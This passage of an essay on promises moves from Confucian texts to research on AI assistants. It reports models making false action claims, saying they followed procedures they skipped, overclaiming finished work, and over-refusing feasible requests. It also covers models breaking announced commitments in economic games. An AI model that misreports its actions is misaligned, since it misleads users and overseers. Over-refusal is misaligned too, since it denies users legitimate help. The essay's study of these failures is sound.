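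Xun Xi could not ask for release, because the duke was dead. When the other person has died, their earlier wishes sometimes help in deciding what to do. In the chapter that contains Xie Yang's story, a sick Jin nobleman tells his son Wei Ke to find a husband for the nobleman's childless concubine after he dies. When his illness gets worse, he orders Wei Ke to bury her with him instead. Wei Ke finds her a husband, explaining that severe illness confuses the mind and that he is following the instructions his father gave while his mind was clear. The narrator shows approval by having the ghost of the woman's father later trip an enemy champion so that Wei Ke can capture him.

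Wei Ke disobeyed an order, and the story does not mention a promise, but his reasoning could apply to promises too. Xun Xi could not have claimed that Duke Xian had ever clearly wanted another heir, but he could have asked whether the duke, if he had known that Li Ke was coming, would have preferred his son alive in exile or dead as a ruler. Such reasoning is easy to abuse because the dead can't contradict it. It is safer when they left some evidence of what they wanted, as Wei Ke's father did.

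If your friend will not release you from the promise, you can warn him that you are going to break it. It is better to do this tonight, so that he has time to find a witness, talk to a lawyer or decide to tell the truth. By morning he will have repeated the story to his employer, and your refusal will hurt him more. The widow who relied on the farmer's grain likewise needed a warning before she turned down her brother. A late warning is less useful, but usually better than none.

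A promiser who will break his word owes early warning to people who will suffer from relying on him, but he should not give it when it would help someone commit the wrong. If Xi Yangsu had told the crown prince that he would not strike, the prince could have found another killer, and a would-be murderer's disappointment is not a reason to help him do that. Xi Yangsu should have warned the duke's wife, if he could do so without being caught. Xie Yang could not have warned the king of Chu either without losing his chance to speak to the city.

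Finally, you can make amends to the person you promised for the harm your promise has caused him. This should not include getting him the false alibi another way, such as by finding someone else to lie for him. But you can truthfully tell the employer that he was at your house until nine, if he was, and go with him when he explains why he lied. You can also apologise for having agreed so quickly, though not for refusing to lie.

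An apology alone may be worth very little. Yiwu, an exiled prince of Jin, promised Qin large rewards if it helped him take the throne after Xun Xi's death. His adviser had encouraged him to be generous, since other people held the country and he had nothing to lose. Qin's army joined the force that put him in power. He then sent an envoy to apologise for the delay in delivering the rewards. Giving away land that the people of Jin depended on might have been wrong, but he kept the whole benefit of his promise while he apologised. He could at least have offered Qin something that was properly his.

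### How far Youzi's saying reaches

On the conditional reading, Analects 1.13 supports the later criticism of Xun Xi better than it supports any judgement on his death. If the promise was far from rightness, he should not have made it, and its harmful consequences should not have surprised him. If it was close to rightness, because the duke had named a lawful heir and a child needed protection, Xun Xi could keep it without doing wrong, and his enemies were simply stronger. Youzi doesn't say how to choose between these descriptions.

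Analects 1.13 gives some support to readers who already think rightness should take priority when it conflicts with *xin*. But the saying is also compatible with the view, found in the moral tract on trust, that people must do whatever they have agreed to do.

Youzi does not choose between the two philosophical positions either. "Can be kept" might suggest that a promise far from rightness has no force, or that it has some force and so will make trouble for the person who made it. Zhu Xi's comment that someone who breaks such a promise is untrustworthy fits the second reading more easily, though it could mean only that the person has disappointed an expectation, not that they still had a duty to keep the promise.

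Youzi's saying does not mention being released from a promise, warning the other person or making amends. One could extend his principle of rightness to cover them, since it is fitting to tell a friend early that you will let him down, and to help him afterwards. Warning and helping him would also be reasonable for someone who had never heard of Youzi, because the friend still has to face his employer in the morning.

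## Do AI systems promise things they cannot or will not do?

AI assistants often write replies that sound like promises. An assistant may tell a user it will send a reminder tomorrow, or read every file before reporting. Such a reply is a commitment if it gives the user reason to count on the assistant to do something later, and it can let the user down whether or not the software has anything like an intention.

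In 2026 several groups of researchers tested whether AI assistants keep such commitments. They were not writing about the *Analects*, but its questions about promises help to sort their results. An assistant may be unable to do what it promised, like the farmer who offered the widow grain he did not have. The ability test would rule out such a promise. An assistant may also be able to do the act but not follow through. Or the act may be wrong. Youzi had this last case in mind, and researchers have hardly measured it.

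### Promises with nothing behind them

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to remind them tomorrow morning to pay the rent, and the chatbot agrees. If it runs only when a user writes to it, as many chatbots do, no reminder will come. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment, meaning a promise of a later act that nothing in the system's tools or runtime (the software that determines when the system runs) can carry out. Unlike a broken promise, it was already impossible to keep when the system made it, so anyone who knows how the system is set up can detect it from the reply alone.

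Tang and colleagues distinguish three types:

- In a **capability failure**, the system has no means of doing the act. It offers to email a summary but has no email tool, or to remember an allergy but keeps no memory between conversations.
- In a **temporal failure**, the act falls at a time when the system will not be running, and it cannot schedule anything. The rent reminder is an example.
- In an **agentive failure**, somebody else has to act and the system has no way to ask them. It says that a colleague will call back, but it cannot contact any colleagues.

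They leave out promises to act after the user's next message, such as an offer to review a file once the user sends it, because the system runs again at that point.

A system with a reminder tool can keep its promise of a reminder, but only if it uses the tool. If it promises the reminder without using the tool, Tang and colleagues call the promise unanchored. If it says "Reminder set" when it has set nothing, they call that a false action claim. They count empty commitments, unanchored promises and false action claims together as failures. They also measure over-refusal, in which the system declines a request it could properly have served, because otherwise a system that refused everything would get a perfect score.

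Their test has 293 requests: 93 for reminders or follow-ups, and 50 each for watching for an event, having a person get in touch, delivering something later, and remembering something for next time. The researchers gave the requests to four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. Each model answered in five setups. In the basic version of each setup, the researchers told the model nothing about when it would run or what it would remember.

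| What the system had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| A clock, a calculator and a document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler | 14.8% |
| The same, plus a memory between conversations | 28.8% |
| The same, plus a way to pass cases to human staff | 23.7% |

The scheduler probably helps most because it can serve 193 of the 293 requests. Each added tool mainly removes the failures it was designed to fix, so a system with a scheduler still promises to remember things it will forget.

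When the models had no tools, they made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have done something they had not in another 8.7%. Qwen failed least often, in 35.5% of its replies, and Ministral most often, in 59.7%. The models declined properly in 41.2% of replies, either saying that they could not do the task or explaining how the user could do it.

Replies to requests to remember something failed 82.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% for requests to watch for an event. The models may have said "I'll remember that" so readily because it is an ordinary polite reply to someone who mentions an allergy.

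Failures without tools also fell from 45.9% to 30.6% when the researchers told the models to act as customer support for an energy company. But 27.3% of the remaining promises were mainly that other people would act, compared with 1.3% for a general assistant. A support agent speaks for an organisation, so it has more opportunity to promise other people's work.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies when it had no tools and no information about its runtime. It made no false action claims in 5,860 replies across all conditions. It mostly declined openly, and when it had a scheduler, it often asked a question before setting anything up. With a scheduler, 1.2% of its promises lacked the necessary tool call, and the margin of error includes zero, so Tang and colleagues' conclusion that such promises remain in every model is too strong for this one.

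### How much weight the 45.9% can bear

A second AI system did most of the labelling. To check it, two people labelled 300 replies by hand. The AI system caught 92% of the failures they found, but they agreed with only 69% of the failures it reported. Where they disagreed, it had typically mistaken a refusal or a clarifying question for an empty promise. Even if every such disagreement counts in the models' favour, the failure rate without tools is at least 31.5%.

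The comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol is weaker because that model, as the checker, judged its own replies. Human labellers saw only the small models' replies. GPT-6.1 Sol also ran with different settings, including a little reasoning before each answer, which the researchers had turned off for the other models. The difference between 45.9% and 4.4% is too large to dismiss, but it does not measure the effect of size alone.

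The choice of requests also raises the rate. The researchers wrote 153 of them from templates because real chat logs contained almost no suitable ones. In replies without tools, the models failed on 51.7% of templated requests and 26.2% of requests adapted from voice-assistant commands, counting both the general assistant and the support role. The difference is partly because the templates supplied nearly all the memory requests, which were the hardest for the models to answer honestly.

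Few people asked the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 to do anything later. Tang and colleagues searched about 49,000 replies from that period and, after correcting for false alarms, estimated 0.39 empty commitments per thousand replies. The 45.9% therefore measures how often small models fail when users ask them to do something later, not how often ordinary conversations contain an empty promise. But if people now ask assistants to follow things up, the 0.39 estimate is a poor guide to present use.

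Each test is also a single exchange in English with simulated tools. A user who asked "Can you really do that?" might get an honest answer, but the tests don't include follow-up questions.

### Three fixes and their price

An AI system makes an empty commitment when it says it will do something its setup doesn't allow. Tang and colleagues tried three ways to correct this mismatch.

The simplest fix added a paragraph of facts to the model's instructions. For a system without tools, these facts were that the model ran only when the user wrote, could not act between messages, did not remember past conversations and could not contact anyone. A stricter version, called a capability card, also told the model to use the right tool now or say plainly that it could not help, and never to promise an act it had not set up. The last fix ran the checker on each finished reply and had the model rewrite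 any reply the checker flagged.

The table gives the changes for the four small models, in percentage points.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Over-refusal, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A paragraph of facts alone helped a good deal when the system had no way to act later. In that setup it cannot over-refuse requests for later action, since none of them is possible. Once the system had a scheduler, the same kind of paragraph made no difference to failures. A model may correctly repeat that it does not run between messages and still not call the tool that would wake it up.

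The capability card removed most of the failures that occurred when the models had no tools. When the models had a scheduler, however, the card raised over-refusal from about 7% to about 16% of the requests they could fulfill. For example, they were more likely to tell a user who asked for a rent reminder that they could not set one, even though they could.

Checking and rewriting did better on both measures. But the researchers scored the rewritten replies with the same checker that had flagged the originals, so they neither rewrote nor counted any failure it missed. This fix also needs an extra pass over every reply, and it changes only the wording. If the model had a scheduler and did not use it, the rewritten reply honestly tells the user that there is no reminder, but the rent may still be late.

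### Forgetting a promise the system could keep

An assistant with the right tools may still forget to act at the right moment. Psychologists call the ability to remember such things prospective memory, which differs from recalling a fact when asked.

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested whether models carry out tasks they have put off. Over a simulated week, the model has to carry on with another activity while deciding whether any of these tasks is due. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which reuses the test, counts 80 points in the week at which the model must decide. The best of eight models, GPT-5.4, reached an F1 score of 65.1%. F1 combines the share of due tasks that the model carried out with the share of its actions that were due. The score falls if the model acts too early as well as if it forgets, so 65.1% does not mean that the model forgot 35% of its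 tasks.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested recall and action separately. With about 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) to keep track of, models were still nearly perfect at retrieving information on request, but their ability to act on it unprompted fell sharply. So an assistant may correctly tell a user what it is supposed to do when the build finishes, and then not do it.

These tests measure whether a model follows through on tasks the researchers set. They don't show how readily a model would take on such tasks if it could decline them.

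### Who can cancel the promise?

Following through also requires keeping track of whether anybody still wants the thing done. Only your friend could have released you from vouching for him. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in a simulated office chat in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* Alice asks a shared assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and the assistant says it will. Somebody later cancels the request, and then the agenda is finalized.

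The researchers wrote the assistant's promise themselves so that every model started from the same words. They then tested whether each of six models kept the promise, dropped it or asked about it. In the results below, the models were not told who could cancel the promise.

Even when nobody cancelled the promise, Llama-3.1-8B dropped it in 64% of runs, Qwen3.8-27B in 31% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%. One task partly explains these rates, because it asked the model to post an announcement without supplying the text.

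When Alice herself cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of runs. Typically, it acknowledged her message but booked the room anyway when the agenda was ready a few turns later. A person who did this would have done what he said, so he would not be untrustworthy in the usual sense, but he would be frustrating to work with because Alice would then have to cancel the room.

The larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, had the opposite problem. They almost never acted after Alice released them, but they dropped her request when a colleague directly cancelled it in 89% and 83% of runs, mostly without asking her. In some offices that might be reasonable, since colleagues often cancel things for one another. Wei et al. leave out direct and implied cancellations by Alice's manager when there is no stated rule, because the right answer would be unclear. The same doubt applies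 to some extent to a colleague. Still, messaging Alice would take only a moment, and otherwise she may arrive on Friday to find she has no room.

A short written policy on who could cancel promises nearly stopped GPT-6.1 Sol from dropping them without consulting Alice when the message came from a person or bot with no authority to cancel. The share it dropped this way fell from 28% to 1%. The policy did not stop the smaller models from carrying out promises after a valid cancellation, and gpt-6-luna did so more often with the policy (49% of runs) than without it (21%).

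Having the model keep a written record of promises and their current status helped there. Qwen3.5-9B's rate of carrying out cancelled promises fell from 67% to 6%. Without the policy, however, the models also recorded cancellations from people who had no right to make them. With both the record and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, up from 49% with the policy alone. An assistant seems to need to know both what it still owes and who can release it from a promise.

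These conversations followed a script, and most results come from one run of each. The results are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often an assistant in a real office would make them.

### Agreeing to a procedure and skipping it

Sometimes an assistant breaks a promise within the same reply. For example, a user asks it to open fifty files one at a time, and it agrees but then processes them in a batch. Shin (2026) reports in *The Compliance Gap* that Claude Sonnet 4 did this in all ten sessions. Six models, several of them well behind the current ones, complied in none of their 60 sessions under the default wording.

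That 0% is hard to interpret because Shin describes the default wording as "check these files", which does not by itself tell anyone to open them individually. When the wording explicitly banned batch reading, Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time, though GPT-4o never did. A single correction brought compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, average compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that some models said they would follow a procedure and did not, and that this depended heavily on the wording and the available tools.

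Shin's more useful finding comes from nine people who read the models' replies without the logs of what the models had done. Taken together, they did not recognise any of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. A model can describe careful work in the same words whether or not it did the work. Confucius learned to watch what people do (5.10), and doing the same with an AI assistant requires checking the log.

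*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which AI agents claim to have completed work they did not finish. Such a claim is a false report about the past, but it often hides the agent's failure to keep a commitment.

### Announcements that the models did not choose

The experiments so far mostly involve mistakes, but *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would depart from an announced plan when they could gain by it. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played six well-known games from economics. In each game, the model learns what it and the other players have publicly announced, then privately chooses what to do. Overall, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with averages for individual models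 ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The models had not promised anything, so this result does not show that AI systems break most of their promises. The researchers assigned every announcement so that all the models would face the same situations, and in each prompt they told the model what it had "publicly announced". They also told the model that its goal was to maximise its own payout, and mentioned no penalty for departing from the announcement.

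In one of the games, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and the players divide it equally. With three players, a token in the pool returns only half a token to the player who gave it, so a player who wants the largest payout gives nothing. If the model's assigned announcement is equally likely to be any number from zero to five, a model that ignores it and always gives nothing will depart from it in five cases out of six, or 83%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini departed from theirs in 83% of cases. They behaved as if the announcement were irrelevant, which is not quite the same as deciding to break a promise. Qwen3-30B, under the same instructions, kept to its announcement every time.

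Shi and colleagues argue that a model that departs from an assigned commitment would probably depart from its own too. They may be right, but their experiment can't establish this. Suppose a stranger tells a man, "Yesterday you said you would give five coins," and the man doesn't remember saying so. His refusal to pay is weak evidence of how he treats his own word.

Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could profit without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their profit would harm it. The comparison is rough because the games differ in which of these opportunities they offer, but it suggests that many models gave some weight to the other players' interests even when told to maximise their own payout.

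The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures. In about half, the reasoning did not mention the announcement. They conclude that most of the models break promises without showing awareness of it, but their counts support this less clearly than they suggest. Only four of the nine models left the announcement out of their reasoning, or mentioned it without acknowledging any departure from it, in more than half of their departures. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer.

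Shi and colleagues published these results in April 2026, and newer models have come out since, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which Tang and colleagues tested. The 56.6% figure comes from earlier models playing games under instructions to win.

### Would an assistant refuse a wrongful promise?

One of Shi and colleagues' examples comes close to Youzi's concern. The model is one of three fishermen who share a lake. If they catch more than nine fish between them, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. The model has announced that it will catch two fish, and the others have announced four each. If all three do what they announced, they will catch ten and the lake will collapse. If the model catches one instead, the lake survives, the others keep four fish each and the model keeps one.

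Shi and colleagues count this departure as a lie, though one that benefits everybody. It looks like the best thing to do by the rightness test. The plan to catch two fish was not rash, because the players announce at the same time and the model could not have known what the others would say. The model is more like the man who promised his cart and then needed it for a sick child than like someone who agreed without thinking. An overall rate of broken announcements does not distinguish a player who saves the lake from one who takes advantage of the others.

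The example shows what a model does once it has a commitment that would be wrong to keep. It can't show whether the model would have avoided making such a commitment, because the researchers made the announcement for it. The other experiments can't show this either, because the acts promised in them are clearly acceptable. Tang and colleagues let the models make their own promises, but the requests are for things like reminders and callbacks, and the difficulty is whether the system can deliver them. Wei and colleagues' assistant books rooms and sends reports.

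Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests provide related evidence, but they usually involve requests to do the harmful thing now. To apply the rightness test, researchers would have to ask an assistant to commit to a later act that it has the tools to carry out, and vary only whether that act is right. For example, a shopkeeper might ask an assistant with email and a scheduler to promise to email all his customers on Friday, either to announce a sale or to claim falsely that the shop across the road has closed.

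The researchers would then need to record both what the assistant said when the shopkeeper asked and what it did on Friday. An assistant that agreed on Monday and refused on Friday would pass a test that checked only whether the false message was sent. But it would still have done what Zhu Xi's muddled man did, and the shopkeeper would have spent the week expecting an email.

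## Should an AI decline commitments it might later have to break?

The shopkeeper who spent the week expecting an email took the assistant's yes as a promise, perhaps wrongly. A person who promises on Monday to do something on Friday will normally still be there on Friday, remember promising, and be free to act. An AI assistant may meet none of these conditions. If it cannot promise at all, it has no promises to decline, and users take its polite phrases too seriously.

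### Can an AI system promise?

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's public statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, notes that Claude can lack persistent memory and can run as many instances at once. The instance that answers on Friday may therefore not know what another agreed to on Monday. Others can also overrule Claude. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, may restrict what it does for their customers. When someone with proper authority tells Claude to stop, Anthropic allows it to object but not to resist by means such as lying or sabotage.

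Human promises survive similar problems. Suppose a hotel clerk promises a guest a quiet room next month and records it in the hotel's system. Even if she has forgotten the guest or left the job by then, whoever is at the desk will honour the booking. Similarly, an assistant's scheduler delivers a reminder even if the model that agreed to it has no record of the conversation. So it makes more sense to ask whether the model, tools and company together can keep a promise than whether the model alone can, and the answer will differ from one product to another.

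An AI that is open to correction can still make promises. A nurse can tell a patient she will sit with him after lunch, though both know she may have to leave for an emergency. She could not honestly promise to sit there whatever the ward manager says. Similarly, if Claude behaves as Anthropic wants, it cannot honestly promise to do something "whatever happens", but it can make an ordinary promise like the nurse's.

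Intention is a harder problem. Sung allows that a person may create an intention by sincerely promising, but nobody knows whether anything comparable happens when a model produces the same words. A strict philosopher could therefore deny that the model has made a promise. The shopkeeper would still have reason to count on the email because of what he read, whatever went on inside the software. If an assistant's words cannot place it under an obligation, it has one more reason to avoid wording that implies one.

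A person who breaks a promise can also make up for it. An assistant can apologise, but it owns nothing it could give the user as compensation, so any compensation has to come from someone else.

### Who answers for a chatbot's word?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which told him he could claim a discount after his flight. According to the news outlet GZERO Media, the airline actually required passengers to apply for the discount and receive it before flying. The judge called Air Canada "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and the airline had to honour what the chatbot had said.

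A Chinese court reached a different result in a case that began in June 2025. A man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he challenged it, the chatbot replied that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if it was wrong and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to the Chinese news site City News Service. He sued the developer there, but asked for only 9,999 yuan.

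CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI“Hallucinations”* lists the developer's defences, including that the chatbot's offer was not a binding declaration by the company and that the company had fulfilled its duty of care. According to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone, the court ruled that an AI cannot make a legally binding expression of intent because it is not a legal person, and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make one on the company's behalf. The court dismissed Liang's claims in January 2026. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

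The two rulings are less opposed than they look. Neither treated the chatbot as able to owe anything. The Canadian judge had to decide who was responsible for what an airline told a customer about its own fares. Airlines grant discounts every day, so the passenger had good reason to believe the chatbot. Liang had much less reason to think a program he was using to look up a university could hand out 100,000 yuan. Gowling WLG also describes the Chinese approach as based on fault, which allows claims against a careless provider even though the chatbot's promise does not count as the provider's own.

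Two cases from two legal systems are not enough to predict how the next one will be decided. A user who plans around a chatbot's promise may need a lawsuit to find out whether the company has to honour it or nobody does. Liang's chatbot also plainly failed the ability test. Courts can decide afterwards who pays for such a promise, but only the system and its builders can prevent it from being made.

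### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution has no separate rule for promises that Claude makes to users, but several of its honesty rules apply to them. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like a hard constraint, its term for a line that Claude must never cross. Claude should not convey more confidence than it has, and should never create a false impression of itself, even through technically true statements. Anthropic also asks Claude to try to "accurately predict [its] own behaviors" when someone asks. A promise is partly a prediction of one's own behaviour, so a model that cannot predict whether it will keep a promise has a reason not to make it.

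Regardless of an operator's instructions, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. This resembles the advice in the *Biaoji* that refusing is better than promising and not delivering.

Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation she has concerns about rather than stop partway through. Claude should ideally raise concerns before starting a task, because an unfinished action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write to 400 tenants about a rent increase. The assistant should ask whether the increase is legal before writing the first letter. If it only begins to doubt this after 200 letters and stops, half the tenants will have a demand they may not have to pay, and the other half will know nothing about it.

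Zhu Xi gave similar advice on timing, but the muddled man in his example leaves behind only a promise, not half-finished work. Anthropic's reason applies to tasks whether or not anyone promised to finish them. Anthropic also says "ideally", which allows for a surgeon who finds something unexpected after she has begun. An assistant halfway through a company's accounts may likewise discover a fraud it could not have known about at the start.

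Anthropic says its hard constraints may sometimes feel wrong to Claude, or even be wrong. It compares keeping them to the way people sometimes keep promises that no longer seem to fit their values, because they want to be "the kind of person who keeps their word". This is a reason to keep some promises despite second thoughts. But the comparison is not an instruction, and it does not require Claude to keep a promise to a user when doing so would harm somebody.

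OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, the company announced a new version, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is care, which includes doing work that people can rely on. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the previous version, of 18 August, introduced a section on the model's capabilities and limits.

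A model that was truthful about what it does would not write "Reminder set" when it had set nothing. Applying the same value to promises takes one more step, because a promise is about what the model will do. But a model that knew its limits would already know enough to decline a request for a reminder it could not send.

OpenAI has also encouraged models to ask questions early. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, to avoid misunderstanding the user. The surgeon in Anthropic's analogy, by contrast, understands what the patient wants but has doubts about doing it.

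Both companies describe what they want their models to do, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not live up to the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

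### A promise of secrecy

Suppose Dana, a nurse, uses an assistant that her hospital provides. She writes that something happened on the ward and that she will explain if the assistant promises to tell nobody.

Youzi was talking about people, and Anthropic does not cite him, so using his saying to judge the assistant's reply extends it to a new kind of speaker. Dana's request is a useful case because the assistant has to answer before it knows the secret. When your friend rang about the burglary, you could have said "Tell me first", but that reply wouldn't help Dana, who wants the promise to make it safe to tell.

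The ability test gives a mixed result. Silence is easier for an AI system to promise than a reminder, because a system that never runs again will never repeat what it heard. But the assistant controls only what it writes, and the hospital may store the conversation where managers can read it. If colleagues share the assistant and it has a memory, it might save the fact that Dana made a mistake on Tuesday without saving her request for silence, and then mention the mistake to someone who asks about Tuesday's shift.

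The assistant could reply, "I won't tell anyone", and keep its word while a manager reads the whole exchange. Dana would take this to mean that nobody at work would find out. Under Anthropic's rule against technically true but misleading statements, the reply is dishonest if the assistant knows that others may read the conversation. It also fails Sung's matching requirement, because the assistant presents itself as a safe place for a secret when it isn't one.

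To apply the rightness test, the assistant has to consider the different things Dana might say, as a doctor does before promising a patient confidentiality. Because many people send Claude similar messages, Anthropic suggests that it imagine a thousand different users sending this one and choose the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them. Most nurses who write what Dana wrote probably have a secret that harms nobody. Dana might be pregnant and not ready to tell her manager. But a few will have given the wrong dose to a patient who is still on the ward, and told no one.

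Even in the dangerous case, the assistant can help without breaking a promise of silence. It can urge Dana to speak to the doctor on duty at once and help her work out what to say. Anthropic wants Claude to give users basic safety information whenever life is at risk. It is also wary of Claude taking drastic steps on its own. If Claude discovers fraud during a task, it should generally raise concerns or decline to continue instead. An assistant that followed this guidance would rarely tell anyone else without Dana's knowledge.

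The promise is more likely to cause trouble when somebody asks what Dana said. Suppose the ward manager writes the next morning to ask whether she mentioned the patient. The assistant could decline to discuss her conversations. Anthropic similarly lets Claude refuse to reveal an operator's confidential instructions but doesn't let it claim that they don't exist, so the assistant could not say that Dana had told it nothing. If the patient was getting worse and nobody knew why, even a polite refusal would be very hard to defend. The flat promise would then have led to the two-sided failure that Zhu Xi describes.

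The assistant could instead say only that it can't promise secrecy. This is honest, and if Dana is pregnant it does her little harm, since she can talk to a friend. But if she gave the wrong dose, she may close the window and tell nobody. The patient then loses whatever chance there was that the assistant would have persuaded her to report it. Dana may also conclude from an unexplained refusal that the assistant would report anything she told it.

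In a third possible reply, the assistant states its conditions: "I won't raise this with anyone else, but the hospital may be able to read what you write here. If a patient could be in danger, I'll urge you to get help straight away, and I won't help you hide it." The assistant should leave out the promise not to raise it with anyone else if it shares a memory with Dana's colleagues and can't control what goes into it. Dana now knows roughly what she would be risking, and can ask her question without naming the patient, speak to someone outside the hospital, or go ahead.

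She may also say nothing, because a frightened person can hear these conditions as a warning that she is in trouble. A warm, unconditional promise might have got the truth out of her and saved the patient. This is a serious objection, and it could be correct for one patient on one night. But the assistant would give the same reply to many other nurses, and once a few learned that managers had read their secrets, the others would stop confiding in it. Anthropic makes a similar argument about honesty, saying that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game", in which a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage people's trust in Claude in all the others. A promise with its conditions stated is therefore the best of these replies, although some people will stay silent because of it.

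### Why an assistant might decline

A broken promise leaves someone worse off than no promise if they gave up another arrangement because of it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a reminder can write themselves a note if it refuses, but probably won't if it agrees.

This is true of human promises as well, but an AI assistant often has fewer ways to limit the damage. A man who realises on Thursday that he can't drive his neighbour to hospital on Friday can ring her that evening, and she can book a taxi. An assistant that runs only when its user writes cannot send a warning, and may have no record that one is needed. Releasing someone from a promise, giving early notice and making amends all require the two parties to be able to reach each other. An assistant that can do none of these things has a stronger reason than a person would to avoid making a mistaken promise.

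The number of users makes the case stronger. A careless clerk disappoints the people who come to her desk, but if a widely used model tends to promise reminders it cannot send, it does so in many conversations at once. Confucius learned from watching Zai Wo to be warier of what people say. Each user of the model sees only their own conversations, so they cannot learn from other users' experience to be warier of what the model says.

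These reasons are strongest when the assistant can already tell that it will fail, and much weaker when failure is only possible, because any promise might fail. If the chance of a server breaking down overnight were enough to rule out a promise, a scheduling assistant would have to decline every reminder, including the ones it could almost certainly deliver.

### What declining costs

An AI's refusal leaves people free to make other arrangements only if they have alternatives. Suppose a woman who looks after her father alone has to give him medicine at ten at night and again at two in the morning. She asks an assistant with a working scheduler to wake her for the second dose. If it declines because schedulers sometimes fail, and nobody else is in the house to wake her, she may sit up until two every night that week.

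People also ask for promises because they want to stop thinking about something. A reminder that might not come is hardly better than none, since the person who asked for it still has to watch the clock. An assistant that only ever says it will try cannot free her from doing that, even if it succeeds every time.

Tang and colleagues found that models already refuse some requests they could carry out. Anthropic opposes this kind of caution, writing that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe. It also worries that a model trained on a narrow rule may learn a broader lesson. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, which might teach a model to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule against making commitments seems at least as likely to have that effect, though Anthropic presents the effect as a risk and reports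 no measurement of it in the constitution.

A company may also have reasons to want an assistant that promises nothing. After *Moffatt*, an airline could reduce its legal risk by making its chatbot accurate about discounts, or by having it refuse to discuss them. Refusing is cheaper, but passengers who ask about discounts then have to wait on the phone. Like the neighbours who kept quiet about their spare grain, an assistant can pass the ability test by never saying anything it can't carry out, and still leave its users no better off.

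### Conditions that still commit the speaker

For the woman with the two o'clock dose, the assistant should set the reminder and tell her what it depends on. It could write, "I've set it for two. It will only reach you if your phone is online and the sound is on." She can check both before she goes to sleep. If missing the dose would be dangerous, the assistant should add that she ought to set an alarm too, because a failure rate that is tolerable for a rent reminder may be far too high for medicine.

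By contrast, "I'll remind you at two, unless something prevents it" adds a condition that applies to every promise and gives her nothing to check. If the reminder doesn't come, the assistant has still kept its word, because something evidently prevented it. A speaker who added enough conditions like that could never break a promise, but nobody would have any reason to want that speaker's promises.

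A condition is more useful when the listener can check whether it holds and the speaker is not the only judge of whether it applies. For example, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of the models it has released (the numbers that make up a trained model) for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement to delete them. An outsider could check whether the company still exists and, in principle, whether a law required deletion, but Anthropic would decide what else counts as an extreme case. On the larger question of whether AI systems will receive appropriate care in future, Anthropic writes, "We cannot promise this future to Claude", and says only that it will try to do its part. This difference in wording fits the ability test, because Anthropic can store files but cannot control what the rest of the world does.

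Conditions about right and wrong are harder to make precise. When the assistant tells Dana that it won't help her hide a danger to a patient, someone has to judge what counts as a danger. That may be the assistant, in which case Dana is relying partly on its later judgement. But the condition is narrow enough for her to see that it doesn't cover a pregnancy and probably does cover a wrong dose. If the assistant had reserved the right to speak up "whenever appropriate", she couldn't have worked out either.

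The shopkeeper's request shows when an assistant can agree conditionally and when it should refuse. If he knows that the shop across the road is still open, the assistant should refuse on Monday to tell his customers that it has closed, because no condition would make the lie acceptable. If he has only heard a rumour that it will close this week, the assistant could agree to send the email on Friday provided that he first confirms the closure, which he can do by crossing the road. If the shop is still open on Friday, the assistant can send nothing without breaking its word.
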